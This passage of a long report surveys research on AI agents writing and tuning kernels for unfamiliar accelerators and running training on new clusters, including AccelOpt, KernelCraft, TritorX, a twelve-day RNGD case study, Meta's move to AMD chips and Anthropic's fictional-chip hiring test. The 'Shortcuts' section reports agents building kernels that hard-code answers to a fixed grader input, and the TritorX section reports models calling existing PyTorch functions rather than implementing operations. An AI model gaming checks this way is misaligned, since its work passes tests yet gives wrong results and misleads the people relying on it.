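3. A compiler translates the kernel or returns an error, which the agent tries to fix.
4. A test program runs the kernel on sample inputs and compares the output with a reference answer, usually from a slow but trusted version of the same operation.
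5. If the two agree within a small tolerance, a profiler times the kernel and shows where the chip is waiting.
6. The agent revises the kernel and returns to step 3.
7. The agent records what it learned for later attempts.

The tolerance is necessary because chips round numbers differently, and the model needs the notes because it loses anything it hasn't saved when the session ends.

*AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran such a loop on Trainium, Amazon's accelerator. In one example, the profiler showed a kernel using less than 8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. A planning agent found that the kernel rearranged the same table 16 times, once in each pass of a loop, and proposed rearranging it once before the loop began. A second agent rewrote the code. A third turned the change into a general rule about reusing results, with a short before-and-after example, and saved it for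 later rounds.

### Instruction sets the models had not seen

*KernelCraft* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the loop works when a model has no example programs to remember. It used three accelerators: PLENA, a research design that exists as a simulator; an AMD neural processing unit (NPU); and Google's Coral NPU, an open design for small devices. The agents wrote assembly code, which lists the chip's instructions one by one, so they couldn't rely on a compiler to handle the details.

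Each agent could check its syntax, run its code, compare the output with the right answer and search the documentation. It had 15 rounds for a single operation, 20 for a combination such as attention, and 25 for a full block such as a transformer layer. Every task came in five sizes. GPT-5.2 did best of the four models:

| Chip | Single operations | Combinations | Full blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
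| PLENA | 37 of 50 | 19 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 56 of 100 |
| Coral NPU | 34 of 60 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 35 of 75 |
| AMD NPU | 16 of 60 | 3 of 35 | 0 of 15 | 19 of 110 |

Gemini 3 Flash came second, with 35, 29 and 12 successes on the three chips. It also wrote the only correct full block in the main test, and that block ran almost eight times as fast as the compiler's version. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded once on each chip. It often used up its output limit on planning before saving any code, so it got no feedback.

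Nie and colleagues partly blame the AMD results on sparse documentation, since the prompt for PLENA was nearly three times as long as AMD's. But the Coral prompt was as short as AMD's, and GPT-5.2 did much better on Coral. A likely reason is that Coral uses RISC-V, an open instruction set with plenty of public code. On an ordinary RISC-V processor, GPT-5.2 solved all ten tasks it tried. When the researchers removed the instruction manual for two of those tasks, it still solved both.

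On the unfamiliar chips, GPT-5.2 solved far fewer tasks with less help. Given only the syntax of PLENA's instructions, it failed at all five sizes of a linear layer, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. It solved one after the researchers added usage examples and timings, and four after they also added full descriptions of what each instruction does. On another four tasks, its successes fell from 11 of 20 to 4 of 20 without the tool for searching the documentation. It solved 13 of 20 combination tasks when it could reason before answering, and none when it couldn't.

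In an extra experiment, Nie and colleagues tested models on SASS, the machine code of Nvidia's GPUs, which Nvidia doesn't document publicly. They put together short notes from an unofficial tool. GPT-5.2 solved 3 of 50 tasks, and the other three models solved none. Programmers rarely need to write SASS because Nvidia's compiler produces it, but the result shows that feedback helps little when the specification is poor.

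Correct kernels could also be very slow. A Google engineer supplied hand-tuned Coral kernels for one type of convolution, an operation common in image recognition. Across three sizes, the agent's kernels took 8, 30 and 63 times as many clock cycles as the engineer's. At the two larger sizes, they were also slower than the compiler's version.

All four models came out before 2026 and were allowed few rounds, so these scores probably understate what a frontier model kept from late 2026 could do.

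### Twelve days on the RNGD

In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, Chun (2026) of the cloud computing company Fluidstack describes a much longer attempt with newer models. The target was the RNGD, an NPU from FuriosaAI. Programmers write for it in furiosa-opt, a recent Rust-based language, and must place data in memory and schedule the arithmetic themselves.

The run was an entry in a public competition to speed up three kernels from one layer of Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model, as it generates text one token at a time. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest reasoning settings, and worked from September 16 to 28, 2026. Up to 36 agents ran at once, sharing access to the chip through a scheduler that allowed the team two jobs at a time, each at most 70 seconds long.

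A paper on the chip's design had appeared in 2024, so the models may have known something about the hardware, though Chun assumes the models had seen little about the chip or its language.

#### Building a manual

The agents began by summarizing the language's manual with a citation for each claim, then checked the 716 citations against the original. The manual fully supported 683 of the claims and contradicted none, and the agents corrected the other 33.

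The agents then tested the chip with microbenchmarks, small programs that each measure one property of the hardware. The RNGD has two clusters of processing units, which together loaded data only 1.47 times as fast as one cluster because they share some resource that limits the flow. The agents planned the later kernels around the measured rate.

They also collected 141 rules about which forms of code the chip and its compiler accept. Each rule about a compiler error includes the exact error message, so an agent that gets the message can look up the rule.

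Partway through the competition, the organizers released a new version of the programming tools, and some of this knowledge went out of date. The agents stopped optimizing to recheck their rules. A script inserted each forbidden form into working kernels and recompiled them to see whether the same error appeared, and the agents repeated measurements on the device. They confirmed 78 rules, rewrote 16 and dropped 2. They could neither confirm nor refute the other 45, so they kept them marked as unverified.

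Nearly a fifth of the rules the agents could recheck needed changing after one software update. Notes on a chip can become outdated within weeks, as a model's training data does over years. But the agents could recheck their notes automatically, with the tools they had used to write them.

#### Searching for faster kernels

Some agents proposed new designs for a whole kernel, and others each tried one change to the best existing version. One agent per kernel kept a notebook that lasted after the others finished. A reviewing agent started every three hours, or whenever progress stalled, and checked whether the current approach was wrong.

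In the feed-forward kernel, for example, the two clusters were exchanging data partway through a calculation. An agent rearranged the work so that each cluster multiplied its own half and they added the results once at the end. The first version moved only 390 to 450 bytes per cycle, compared with the existing kernel's 554. The agent then rebuilt it to load larger pieces, which raised the rate to 519 to 533. That was still slower, but removing the earlier exchange more than made up for it, and the kernel's graded time fell by about 3%.

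Small gains like this were hard to measure because, under the competition's original grading system, repeated runs of the same kernel typically differed by 8.5%. Eventually, the agents accepted a change only after comparing it with the current best version in up to 11 pairs of runs.

They had first tried to save device time by relying on the compiler's estimate of how long a kernel would take, but four changes with predicted gains of 7% to 14% gained at most 2.7% on the chip. They could use the estimate to spot a big improvement, but they had to run the kernel on the device to confirm a small one.

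#### The result

The final kernels were 3.75, 11.17 and 19.16 times as fast as the official starting versions. The competition scored teams by the geometric mean of their speedups (the cube root of the product of the three), which was 9.29 for this entry. The entry ranked seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard.

Much of that speedup reflects slow starting kernels. Chun estimated the fewest cycles the chip would need to load each kernel's weights. The starting kernels took 4.6 to 21.3 times that minimum, and the final ones took 1.11 to 1.25 times that minimum. Getting that close to the estimated limit is better evidence of skill than the 9.29-fold speedup. The rank is harder to interpret because Chun doesn't say how the other teams worked or how much AI they used.

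#### Shortcuts

The agents also proposed ways to cheat. The original grader always used the same input, so a kernel could skip part of the calculation by having the answer built in. One shortcut assumed that the token was always at position 137 in the text. Chun accepted such shortcuts at first to see how far they could raise the score.

The organizers then changed the inputs. Chun concluded from reading the new grader that 6 of the 10 shortcuts would fail. Chun banned all 10, briefly allowed the other four again, and then banned them permanently. A model meant to screen the kernels had not stopped the shortcuts because its instructions were to let them through. Chun now counts the shortcuts as cheating and excludes all 44 affected submissions from the results. The final kernels do the full calculation.

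In a real project, a kernel like this would pass its tests and then give wrong results. A team that restarted AI training with such kernels might not notice until the training run went wrong.

The case is also limited to a single run on three kernels, all for using a model rather than training one. The agents always had their collected notes, so nobody knows how much the notes helped. Nobody compared them with a model that knew the RNGD well, so the run shows that unfamiliarity can be overcome in 12 days, but not how much sooner a model that knew the chip would have finished.

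### Filling a whole software library

A chip needs more than three good kernels to be usable for training. PyTorch programs use hundreds of operations, and if the chip doesn't support one of them, the program either stops or runs that step on a slower ordinary processor.

In *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs*, Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues (2025) built TritorX to fill these gaps on MTIA, Meta's in-house accelerator, which has its own dialect of Triton. They aimed for correct kernels and ignored speed. For each operation, TritorX gave an open-weight model PyTorch's description of the operation and three sample kernels, but no manual for the chip.

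Hammond and colleagues left out the manual deliberately. They had tried writing the chip's rules into the prompt, which took a lot of human work, and found that simpler prompts did better. The compiler's error messages supplied the rules instead. For example, MTIA requires programs to access memory in line with 32-byte boundaries, and a kernel that breaks this rule triggers an error message with a detailed explanation. Tschand and colleagues found that documentation made a large difference on Google's TPUs, where the error messages left out the rules. A team with good error messages may therefore need little documentation.

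Over several runs, TritorX produced correct kernels for 481 of 568 operations (84.7%). Each kernel had to pass every relevant PyTorch test, from a total of more than 20,000. A single run with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b covered 72% of the operations. On 200 MTIA devices, 95% of a run finished in two hours, and the hardest operations took another six to eight hours.

The system also worked on a chip that Meta had not yet built. Hammond and colleagues replaced the devices with QEMU, a program that imitates one processor on another, and used it to imitate a future generation of MTIA. A single run with gpt-oss-120b covered 73.1% of operations, about the same as on the existing chip. The system also found compiler failures and missing features, which they reported to Meta's engineers.

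A chip maker could use this method during a pause to have basic software ready before a new chip leaves the factory. The future MTIA probably shared much of its software with the current one, so this was an easier case than a chip from a new company. QEMU imitates what a processor does but not how long it takes, so it can't show whether a kernel is fast.

Some models wrote kernels that called an existing PyTorch function instead of implementing the operation. TritorX includes a checker that rejects such kernels and also catches code that MTIA's Triton dialect doesn't allow. Without the checker, coverage in a single run with gpt-oss-120b fell from 72.0% to 68.7%.

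Hammond and colleagues then found that TritorX covered 87.2% of the operations needed for one training step of NanoGPT, a small language model. For three recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, it covered about 80%. Engineers would still have to supply the rest.

Another Meta system aims for speed as well. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes how the system looks up MTIA's constraints in a knowledge base, since the models' training data contains nothing about Meta's private designs. The system produced correct kernels for all 160 operations tested on each of three types of hardware. According to Meta, it cut development from weeks to hours, and its best kernel was 17 times as fast as PyTorch's version.

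The perfect score isn't comparable with TritorX's 84.7%, which covers far more operations. Meta also designs the MTIA and employs the people who know it best. An outside team with a few stolen chips would not have that knowledge base, though its agents could start building one, as agents did for the RNGD.

*KernelEvolve* also reports that experts working without AI need two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one platform, and that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and forces them to redesign many kernels.

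### From correct kernels to fast ones

With enough attempts, the loop can also make up much of the speed that first drafts lack. Zhang and colleagues started with 14 working Trainium kernels, most of them produced by Amazon's compiler. These averaged 49% of the chip's theoretical peak on the first Trainium and 45% on the second. AccelOpt raised the averages to 61% and 59%.

It did so by trying many versions. Chun gives its settings as 16 rounds of up to 144 new kernels, or up to about 2,300 attempts per task. After each round, AccelOpt kept the best six kernels and built on those. Zhang and colleagues found that the saved lessons affected the cost of reaching good kernels, but did not significantly improve the best ones if the system tried enough versions. Open-weight models matched Claude Sonnet 4's gains at one twenty-sixth of the cost.

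Google has had similar success with its TPUs. In *MaxKernel*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 50 operations from *JAXBench*. With 100 separate attempts at each operation and no feedback, the model wrote a correct kernel for only 10. With MaxKernel's feedback loop, limited to five rounds, it typically solved 48. Running the loop five times and keeping the best kernel for each operation solved all 50. The loop could also look up documentation, so feedback may not account for all of the improvement.

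For eight of the operations, Wang and colleagues compared the results with kernels that experts had tuned by hand. The best of the five runs averaged 2.69 times the speed of the compiler's code, and the experts' kernels averaged 2.43 times. Gemini 3 Flash had fallen well short of the experts on the same operations, even with documentation. But MaxKernel did much worse than the experts on one operation, a form of attention for texts of uneven length. Its kernel was only 1.42 times as fast as the compiler's code, while the experts' kernel was 4.65 times as fast.

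### How much comes from memory

These successes don't show whether the models were learning about the chip or mainly recalling methods they already knew. The difference matters for a retained model because its knowledge becomes more out of date with each year of the pause, while its ability to search does not decline.

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search*, describe the difference with a simple formula. At each step, the system chooses its next attempt from two things:

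next attempt = *q*(*θ*, *c*)

Here *θ* stands for what guides the search and *c* for the record of earlier attempts and their results. A classical search program updates *θ* after every test. In a language model, *θ* is the weights. These stay fixed, so feedback can change only the record the model reads, *c*, and not how the model interprets it.

To test whether this matters, they compared CUDA with TVM IR, a much rarer language for describing kernels. Three open-weight models revised each kernel over five rounds. Between the first round and the fifth, the share of correct kernels generally rose for CUDA but fell for TVM IR. For gpt-oss-120b on one set of tasks, it rose from 44% to 60% for CUDA and fell from 34% to 25% for TVM IR.

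The practical loss for a retained model on a new chip is smaller than these figures suggest, because they describe the kernels in each round, not the best found so far. Once a kernel worked, the system prompted the model to make it faster, and the change sometimes broke it. A team that saves each working version, as MaxKernel does, loses nothing when a later one fails. Redko and colleagues also warn that the two tasks differed in their starting programs as well as their languages. The models started from a PyTorch program for CUDA and from a working but slow TVM IR program for TVM IR.

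Their other results are more convincing. They asked two models to write CUDA kernels for ten input sizes, and the models kept choosing the same few values for settings such as tile size. For matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. These choices could make a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than one with settings suited to the input size. Telling the models to pay attention to the input size made no difference.

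MetaSchedule, a search program that contains no language model and learns only from its own tests, did about as well as the models at the usual input sizes. At unusually small sizes, its kernel was faster in 65% to 71% of cases.

A retained model may therefore keep using settings that suited the old chips. This is one of the easier problems to fix, because an ordinary program can try hundreds of tile sizes without a language model. MaxKernel already tests such settings automatically. The model is more useful for the overall design of a kernel, which depends more on general methods and less on the details of one chip.

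What a model remembers from training still determines how good its first draft is, and so how much testing it needs. GPT-5.2 needed no manual for the RISC-V instructions it had learned in training, but got almost nowhere with Nvidia's SASS instructions, which it knew poorly and had few notes on. A new Nvidia generation would usually fall between these two cases, since most of the programming model stays the same and Nvidia publishes a manual for the rest.

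### What the loop needs

A team that restarts training on unfamiliar chips needs a specification, a compiler, enough time on a device or simulator, and a reference answer. Some of these are much easier to withhold than others.

The specification doesn't have to be a finished manual. TritorX managed with error messages, and the agents on the RNGD measured what the manual left out. But the model needs some source of information about which instructions exist, because it can't discover them by guessing. An agreement that kept manuals secret would most harm a team whose compiler also gave unhelpful errors.

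A team that stole chips without their compiler would be much worse off than one that bought them. It might have to write in assembly, and would first need a tool to turn that assembly into code the chip can run. GPT-5.2 solved less than a fifth of its assembly tasks on AMD's NPU.

Device time is a small obstacle for anyone who already has a training cluster. If TritorX had kept all 200 devices busy for ten hours, it would have used 2,000 device-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips provides in 12 minutes. The RNGD agents could have used at most 566 device-hours in their 12 days.

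Needing a chip to test on is a larger obstacle for a team that wants its software ready before the chips arrive. That team needs a simulator, probably from the chip maker. Detailed simulators are also slow. Nie and colleagues kept their Coral tasks small enough for each simulation to finish within two and a half minutes, and real training kernels are far larger.

A reference answer for a single operation is easy to get. Matrix multiplication, for example, gives the same result on any hardware, apart from rounding, so the team can check the new chip's output against that of an old chip or an ordinary processor. The team only has to vary the test inputs so that a kernel can't pass by returning a hard-coded answer.

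Nobody knows in advance what the finished weights of a full training run should be, so there is no correct answer to check them against. The team can compare a short run on the new chips with the same run on old ones, which will catch many arithmetic errors. But this won't catch faults that appear only at full scale, where each round of testing takes far longer than it does for a kernel.

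## New interconnects and training across whole clusters

A team with good kernels for every operation still has to keep thousands of chips running them in sync for weeks. In each training step, every group of chips processes its own share of the text. The groups then combine their gradients, the numbers the software uses to adjust the weights. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so one stopped chip holds up all the others. If a chip miscalculates but keeps running, its error can spread into the weights they all share.

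The agents that learned to program the RNGD faced none of this, because they wrote kernels for a single chip. A team restarting frontier training would also need to know how the new chips are linked and how they fail.

### From groups of 8 to racks of 72

For years, Nvidia clusters were usually built from servers with eight GPUs each. Fast links called NVLink connect the GPUs within a server, and slower network cards connect the servers to each other. A B200 can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other GPUs in its group, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026). A 400-gigabit network card carries 50 gigabytes per second, an eighteenth as much.

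Distance also adds delay. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network in which messages take 7 times as long between nearby racks as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings.

With Blackwell, Nvidia began selling racks in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs. AMD's MI350X still comes in groups of eight, with a direct link between each pair. Each chip can send 538 gigabytes per second in total, but only about 77 to any one neighbor. AMD designed its Helios rack to connect 72 of the newer MI455X chips through switches.

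In Google's large TPU systems, each chip instead has direct links to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect. One system of the 2025 Ironwood generation has 9,216 chips. Messages between distant chips pass through other chips, so programmers try to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to nearby chips.

The training data of a model with a 2023 cutoff would cover TPU grids and eight-GPU servers, but not 72-GPU racks. It would also include many layouts designed around eight-GPU servers. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) lists the published layouts of six large models. Three of these layouts, including Llama 3's, split individual multiplications eight ways.

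### How a larger group changes the best layout

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Suppose a model has 64 layers with 64 experts each, and 64 GPUs hold one copy of it. A team could arrange it in two ways:

- Staged layout: eight groups of eight GPUs hold eight layers each, and tokens pass through the groups in turn. Each GPU holds eight experts from each of its group's layers.
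- Wide layout: every GPU holds one expert from every layer.

Both layouts put 64 experts on each GPU. At each layer, a GPU starts with 8,192 tokens, each a list of 8,192 16-bit numbers. Together they form the same 134-megabyte table as in the earlier multiplication example. Each token goes to one expert and returns, with the tokens spread evenly across the experts. The expert does two multiplications, which take about 2.0 milliseconds at half the B200's peak speed.

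In the staged layout, seven-eighths of the tokens go to another GPU in the group. The round trip over NVLink takes 0.26 milliseconds, which brings the total to 2.26 milliseconds. But the last group is idle until the first batch has passed through the other seven. Sending 32 batches through takes 39 turns, and each GPU works during only 32 of those turns. The average time is therefore 2.26 × 39/32, or about 2.8 milliseconds.

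The wide layout avoids this idle time, but tokens may travel to any of the 64 GPUs. With eight-GPU servers, seven-eighths of the tokens cross the slow network, and the round trip takes 4.7 milliseconds. In a 72-GPU rack, every token stays on NVLink, and the round trip takes 0.29 milliseconds.

| Layout | Servers of 8 GPUs | Rack of 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 2.8 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Wide | 6.7 ms | 2.3 ms |

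The staged layout is better on the old servers, but the wide one is better in the rack. If a retained model kept using the staged layout in a rack, the work would take about 20% longer, with no error message to explain why. The example leaves out attention and uneven traffic. It also assumes the GPUs never calculate and communicate at the same time, although good training software overlaps the two.

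### Meta's move to AMD chips

The October 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed account of a large company, in this case Meta, moving its training to another maker's chips. Meta had spent years tuning its software for Nvidia chips. It began running finished models on AMD chips in 2024, and the MI350X is the first AMD chip it has used for large-scale training. The paper mainly covers models that recommend posts and advertisements, which Meta trains in separate jobs of 8 to 128 GPUs.

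Getting the code to run was fairly easy. AMD's tools translate CUDA programs, and Meta's AI agents fix the compiler errors that remain. When AMD has no equivalent of a small Nvidia library, the agents can write a substitute.

Making the code fast took much more redesign. At first, AMD's communication library was half as fast as Nvidia's. One of its protocols sent data in 128-byte pieces, but AMD's chips handle memory in 64-byte lines and had to split each piece. Engineers switched to 64-byte packets, each with 56 bytes of data and 8 bytes that signal its arrival. This doubled the speed of two common exchanges. They also changed the number of network connections used for different kinds of traffic, and sent some messages directly instead of passing them around a ring of GPUs.

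| Part of the system | Problem on the MI350X | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication library | Half the speed of Nvidia's | New packets, routes and connection settings | Within 10% to 15% of Nvidia's |
| Kernels in which many threads update one number | Eight sections of the chip had to coordinate every update | Add up results locally first | Up to 4.3 times as fast in one kernel |
| Model settings | Chosen for the B200's 180 gigabytes of memory, not the MI350X's 288 | Larger batches and less repeated calculation | 1.26 times as fast for one model |
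| Monitoring | Less developed than Nvidia's | Add the missing measurements | Engineers can compare both makers' chips directly |
| Checks for wrong results | AMD's tool missed many faulty chips | Repeat steps and compare GPUs | More than twice as many faults caught |

On ten production models, the MI350X ran at 82% to 130% of the B200's speed, averaging 101%. The comparison favors AMD somewhat, because Meta runs its MI350Xs at 1,000 watts but limits its B200s to 750 instead of the usual 1,000. The AMD chips took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on matrix multiplication, which matters more for language models. Zhang and colleagues mention successful work on language models with more than 2,000 MI350Xs but give no speeds.

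The paper doesn't give the project's length. AMD launched this generation of chips in June 2025, 16 months before the paper, though Meta may have had some earlier. By the time of the paper, training failures had fallen by more than half from their peak but were still higher than on Nvidia's chips.

Switching makers is a bigger change than buying Nvidia's next generation, so Meta's case probably overstates the work for a team that stays with Nvidia. But Meta had advantages that a covert team would lack, such as AMD employees among the paper's nearly 60 authors. A chip can perform far below its specifications if its software is immature. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AMD's earlier MI300X reached less than half its advertised speed in independent tests, mainly because of immature libraries.

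Some of this work needs doing only once. Meta and AMD have contributed their changes to open-source software, and the training framework described in *Miles v0.1* (2026) already runs the same training loop on both makers' GPUs. Its users still have to choose number formats their chips support.

### DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the MI355X

DeepSeek released V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, in April 2026. It combines three kinds of attention and carries information between layers in four parallel streams instead of one. AMD describes how its engineers prepared the MI355X to train a model of this design. Much of the difficulty came from the design itself, which Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training software, could not handle without changes.

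The first version processed 439.5 trillion operations per second on each GPU, and the final one processed 1,378.8 trillion. Combining many small operations into larger kernels nearly doubled the speed and freed 22 gigabytes of memory. Better attention kernels added 9%, and faster handling of the experts added another 22%.

The last 18% came from dividing the work differently and using the freed memory to avoid repeating calculations. The software had split the layers almost evenly into four stages, but the last stage had extra work at the end of the model. Moving two layers off that stage reduced the waiting. The best division kept changing as the kernels improved, so the engineers had to keep adjusting it.

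This evidence is about speed on 32 GPUs, in test runs of only ten steps, which are too short to show whether a long run would survive faults. The engineers also used a simpler optimizer than DeepSeek's and did not train the component that selects which text the attention mechanism uses. After a pause, a team could avoid most of the design-related work by training a type of model already covered in the retained model's training data.

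### How often large clusters fail

The best-known record of faults comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, reported in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. Automatic recovery still kept the system training more than 90% of the time.

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a later job on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 Blackwell B200 GPUs. The table shows all three records on the same scale, assuming eight GPUs per server.

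| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 |
| Blackwell cluster, 504 B200s | 4.9 |

The B200 figure rests on few failures and a different way of counting them, so it doesn't show that Blackwell is less reliable.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Scaling the rate from their 32,000-GPU job in proportion to the number of GPUs would give one every 50 minutes, so failures may increase faster than the number of GPUs. With ordinary methods, recovery takes up to 10 of the 18 minutes between failures, and the cluster spends only 44% of its time training. Their new method restarts only the affected group of GPUs while the other groups continue, which raises the time spent training to 80%.

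The common causes of interruptions also change. In Meta's later job, faults in devices attached through PCIe, a standard connection inside servers, rose from a negligible share to 18% of interruptions. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s. A retained model might therefore check first for faults that were common on older hardware.

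Interruptions are much less of a problem for small clusters. At the rates in the table, which range from 2.3 to 4.9, a covert project with 1,000 GPUs would be interrupted roughly every two to four days. Even if it lost an hour to each interruption, it would lose only 1% to 3% of its time.

### What testing can and can't teach

A bad kernel usually fails a test within seconds, but many cluster faults are too rare to appear that quickly. At Meta's later rate of interruptions, a team with ten test servers would wait about six weeks for one. Waiting for faults on a larger cluster is expensive, and Salpekar and colleagues could not afford to repeat their recovery experiments at full scale to average out random variation.

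Some faults only slow the cluster down. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one 4,096-GPU job in which random slow spells wasted 7% of the computing time. According to research cited in *MCCL* (2026), network congestion can slow a job for over an hour and then disappear before anyone finds the cause.

The evidence can also point to the wrong machine. Wang explains that when one chip fails to join an exchange, all the others wait, and a healthy one may be the first to report a problem. In one study he cites, engineers took more than half an hour on average to find a faulty machine by hand, and sometimes days.

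Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without an error, is harder still. It caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports. In Meta's later job, engineers traced 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly became enormous.

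Teams can make up for some of this by causing faults on purpose. Salpekar and colleagues caused about 1,500 failures in jobs with hundreds of GPUs, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Wang's software has chips repeat equivalent work and looks for the one whose result differs from the majority. These methods don't depend much on a particular chip, so a retained model's knowledge of them should last. But a team can only imitate faults it has thought of, and Meta found new kinds when it ran the MI350X at scale.

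### AI agents on clusters

Tuning for speed is different, because a short run clearly shows whether a change helped. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Amazon that starts with a working training setup, changes a setting, runs a few steps and studies the result. On three of Amazon's own models, the agent achieved an average speedup of 1.7 times over expert-tuned settings.

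The most relevant test for a retained model used GLM-4.5, an open-weight model whose public settings targeted H100s. On 128 B200s, the agent made training 34% faster on average, taking about 6.4 hours and 669 GPU-hours. It had no web access, though its instructions included lessons from earlier tuning. In one run, it confined the experts' traffic to eight-GPU servers. When it later let the traffic cross between servers again, training was about 38% slower. Through testing, the agent had found the kind of effect calculated in the layout example.

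This is good evidence that an agent can fix outdated settings within a day, at least when training already works. But a faster setting can also change what the model learns. The system's checks caught all five planted faults in the calculation of predictions but missed all nine in a group that mostly affected how training updates the weights. Fan and colleagues recommend a full training run before production, which is the expensive kind of test.

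Simulation can reduce the hardware needed for tuning. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that uses kernel measurements from one server or less and calculates the communication for a whole cluster. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs was within 4.7% of the measured speed. In less than 30 minutes, an AI agent using the simulator found settings for another model that were 27% faster than AMD's published ones. The simulator can also estimate speeds for unreleased chips, but it doesn't reproduce random hardware faults.

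Writing new communication code is harder than adjusting settings. Ma, Li and colleagues' (2026) *CommBench* gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of 101 tasks. The model wrote correct code for 57.4% of them, and for 30.7% the code was also at least 95% as fast as an expert's. Five rounds of feedback raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successes from 20 to 42, but it still solved none of the tasks that used MSCCL++, a specialized communication library, because it lacked the necessary knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro used more rounds for the same money as GPT-5.5's single attempt and did better, with 66.3% of tasks correct and 45.5% both correct and fast.

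Agents also struggle to find the main cause of a slowdown. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), only 44% of attempts produced a valid improvement, and the agents often fixed a minor problem while missing the main one. Longer runs may help. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 12 to 24 hours per AI infrastructure task, and 135 of 150 runs were still improving in the second half.

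There is less evidence on diagnosing faults. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), which covers failures in distributed software generally, agents often found the right component but not the faulty lines of code. Monitoring software can do much of the search before an agent or an engineer takes over. The system that Zhou and colleagues built at Tencent records what each GPU is doing and narrows tens of thousands of possible sources of a fault to a few. On unfamiliar hardware, a team might first have to build that monitoring, as Meta did for its AMD chips.

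## How human engineers compare

A team restarting after a pause could hire people to replace a retained model or work beside it, but the new chips might be just as unfamiliar to those people.

A fair comparison would give the engineers and the model the same new system, with the same manuals, compiler, test equipment and time. The engineers would also need to have spent several years away from frontier training. No published test meets all these conditions. The existing evidence mostly compares a current model with engineers who do this work regularly, so both are more up to date than they would be after a pause.

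### A hiring test on a fictional chip

The closest thing to a fair test is a take-home task that Anthropic has used since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make training and inference run fast. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that over 1,000 people have completed it, and dozens of them now work for the company.

Hume, a lead on the performance team, wrote a simulator for a fictional accelerator that resembles a TPU in some ways. The programmer decides what to keep in a small, fast memory, a single instruction can process many numbers, and several circuits can work in the same clock cycle if the program packs their instructions together. Candidates speed up a program that moves many inputs through a decision tree. Hume kept neural networks out of the task because most performance engineers had never worked on them and could learn the details on the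 job. Candidates can inspect every instruction the simulated chip executes, and they may use AI.

The engineers at first had four hours to complete the task. By May 2025, more than half of them would have scored higher by handing all of it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them. Hume found where Opus 4 began to do poorly, started a second version of the task from there, and cut the time limit to two hours.

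The second version lasted several months. Then a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result within two hours. The person who achieved that human result had relied heavily on Claude 4.

Anthropic has since released the task publicly. According to Anthropic's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge*, the starting program takes 147,734 clock cycles. The table compares that count with the scores Hume reports. In most of these runs, the model worked inside software that lets it spend extra computation on a problem.

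| Result | Clock cycles | Speedup over the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 68 times |
| Opus 4.5, casual session, about equal to the best person in two hours | 1,790 | 83 times |
| Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computation | 1,579 | 94 times |
| Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours | 1,548 | 95 times |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 99 times |
| Opus 4.5, many hours with improved software | 1,363 | 108 times |

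People still beat Claude when they had unlimited time. Hume writes that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had produced, but gives no cycle count for it. Some of the strongest entrants wrote small compilers. After its first two hours, Opus 4.5 removed only 6% of the remaining cycles in another nine and a half hours, although better software around the model later removed more.

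Opus 4.5 also had some help in the session that Hume watched. It stopped early because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory speed ruled out any further gain. After Hume told it how few cycles were possible, it resumed work and found the trick.

Because the chip is fictional, neither the model nor the engineers could have studied it beforehand. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can beat most engineers at optimizing a small program for a new chip, at least over a few hours and with a good simulator. The two-hour limit favors the model because people typically spend half of that time reading, while an hour of reading hardly matters in a project of several months.

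Several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from undergraduate study. One early hire began optimizing kernels immediately and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. A team restarting after a pause might manage without veterans if it could find people with strong general skills. But Anthropic found these engineers by advertising publicly and testing a thousand applicants, which a covert project can't do.

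### Stranger puzzles

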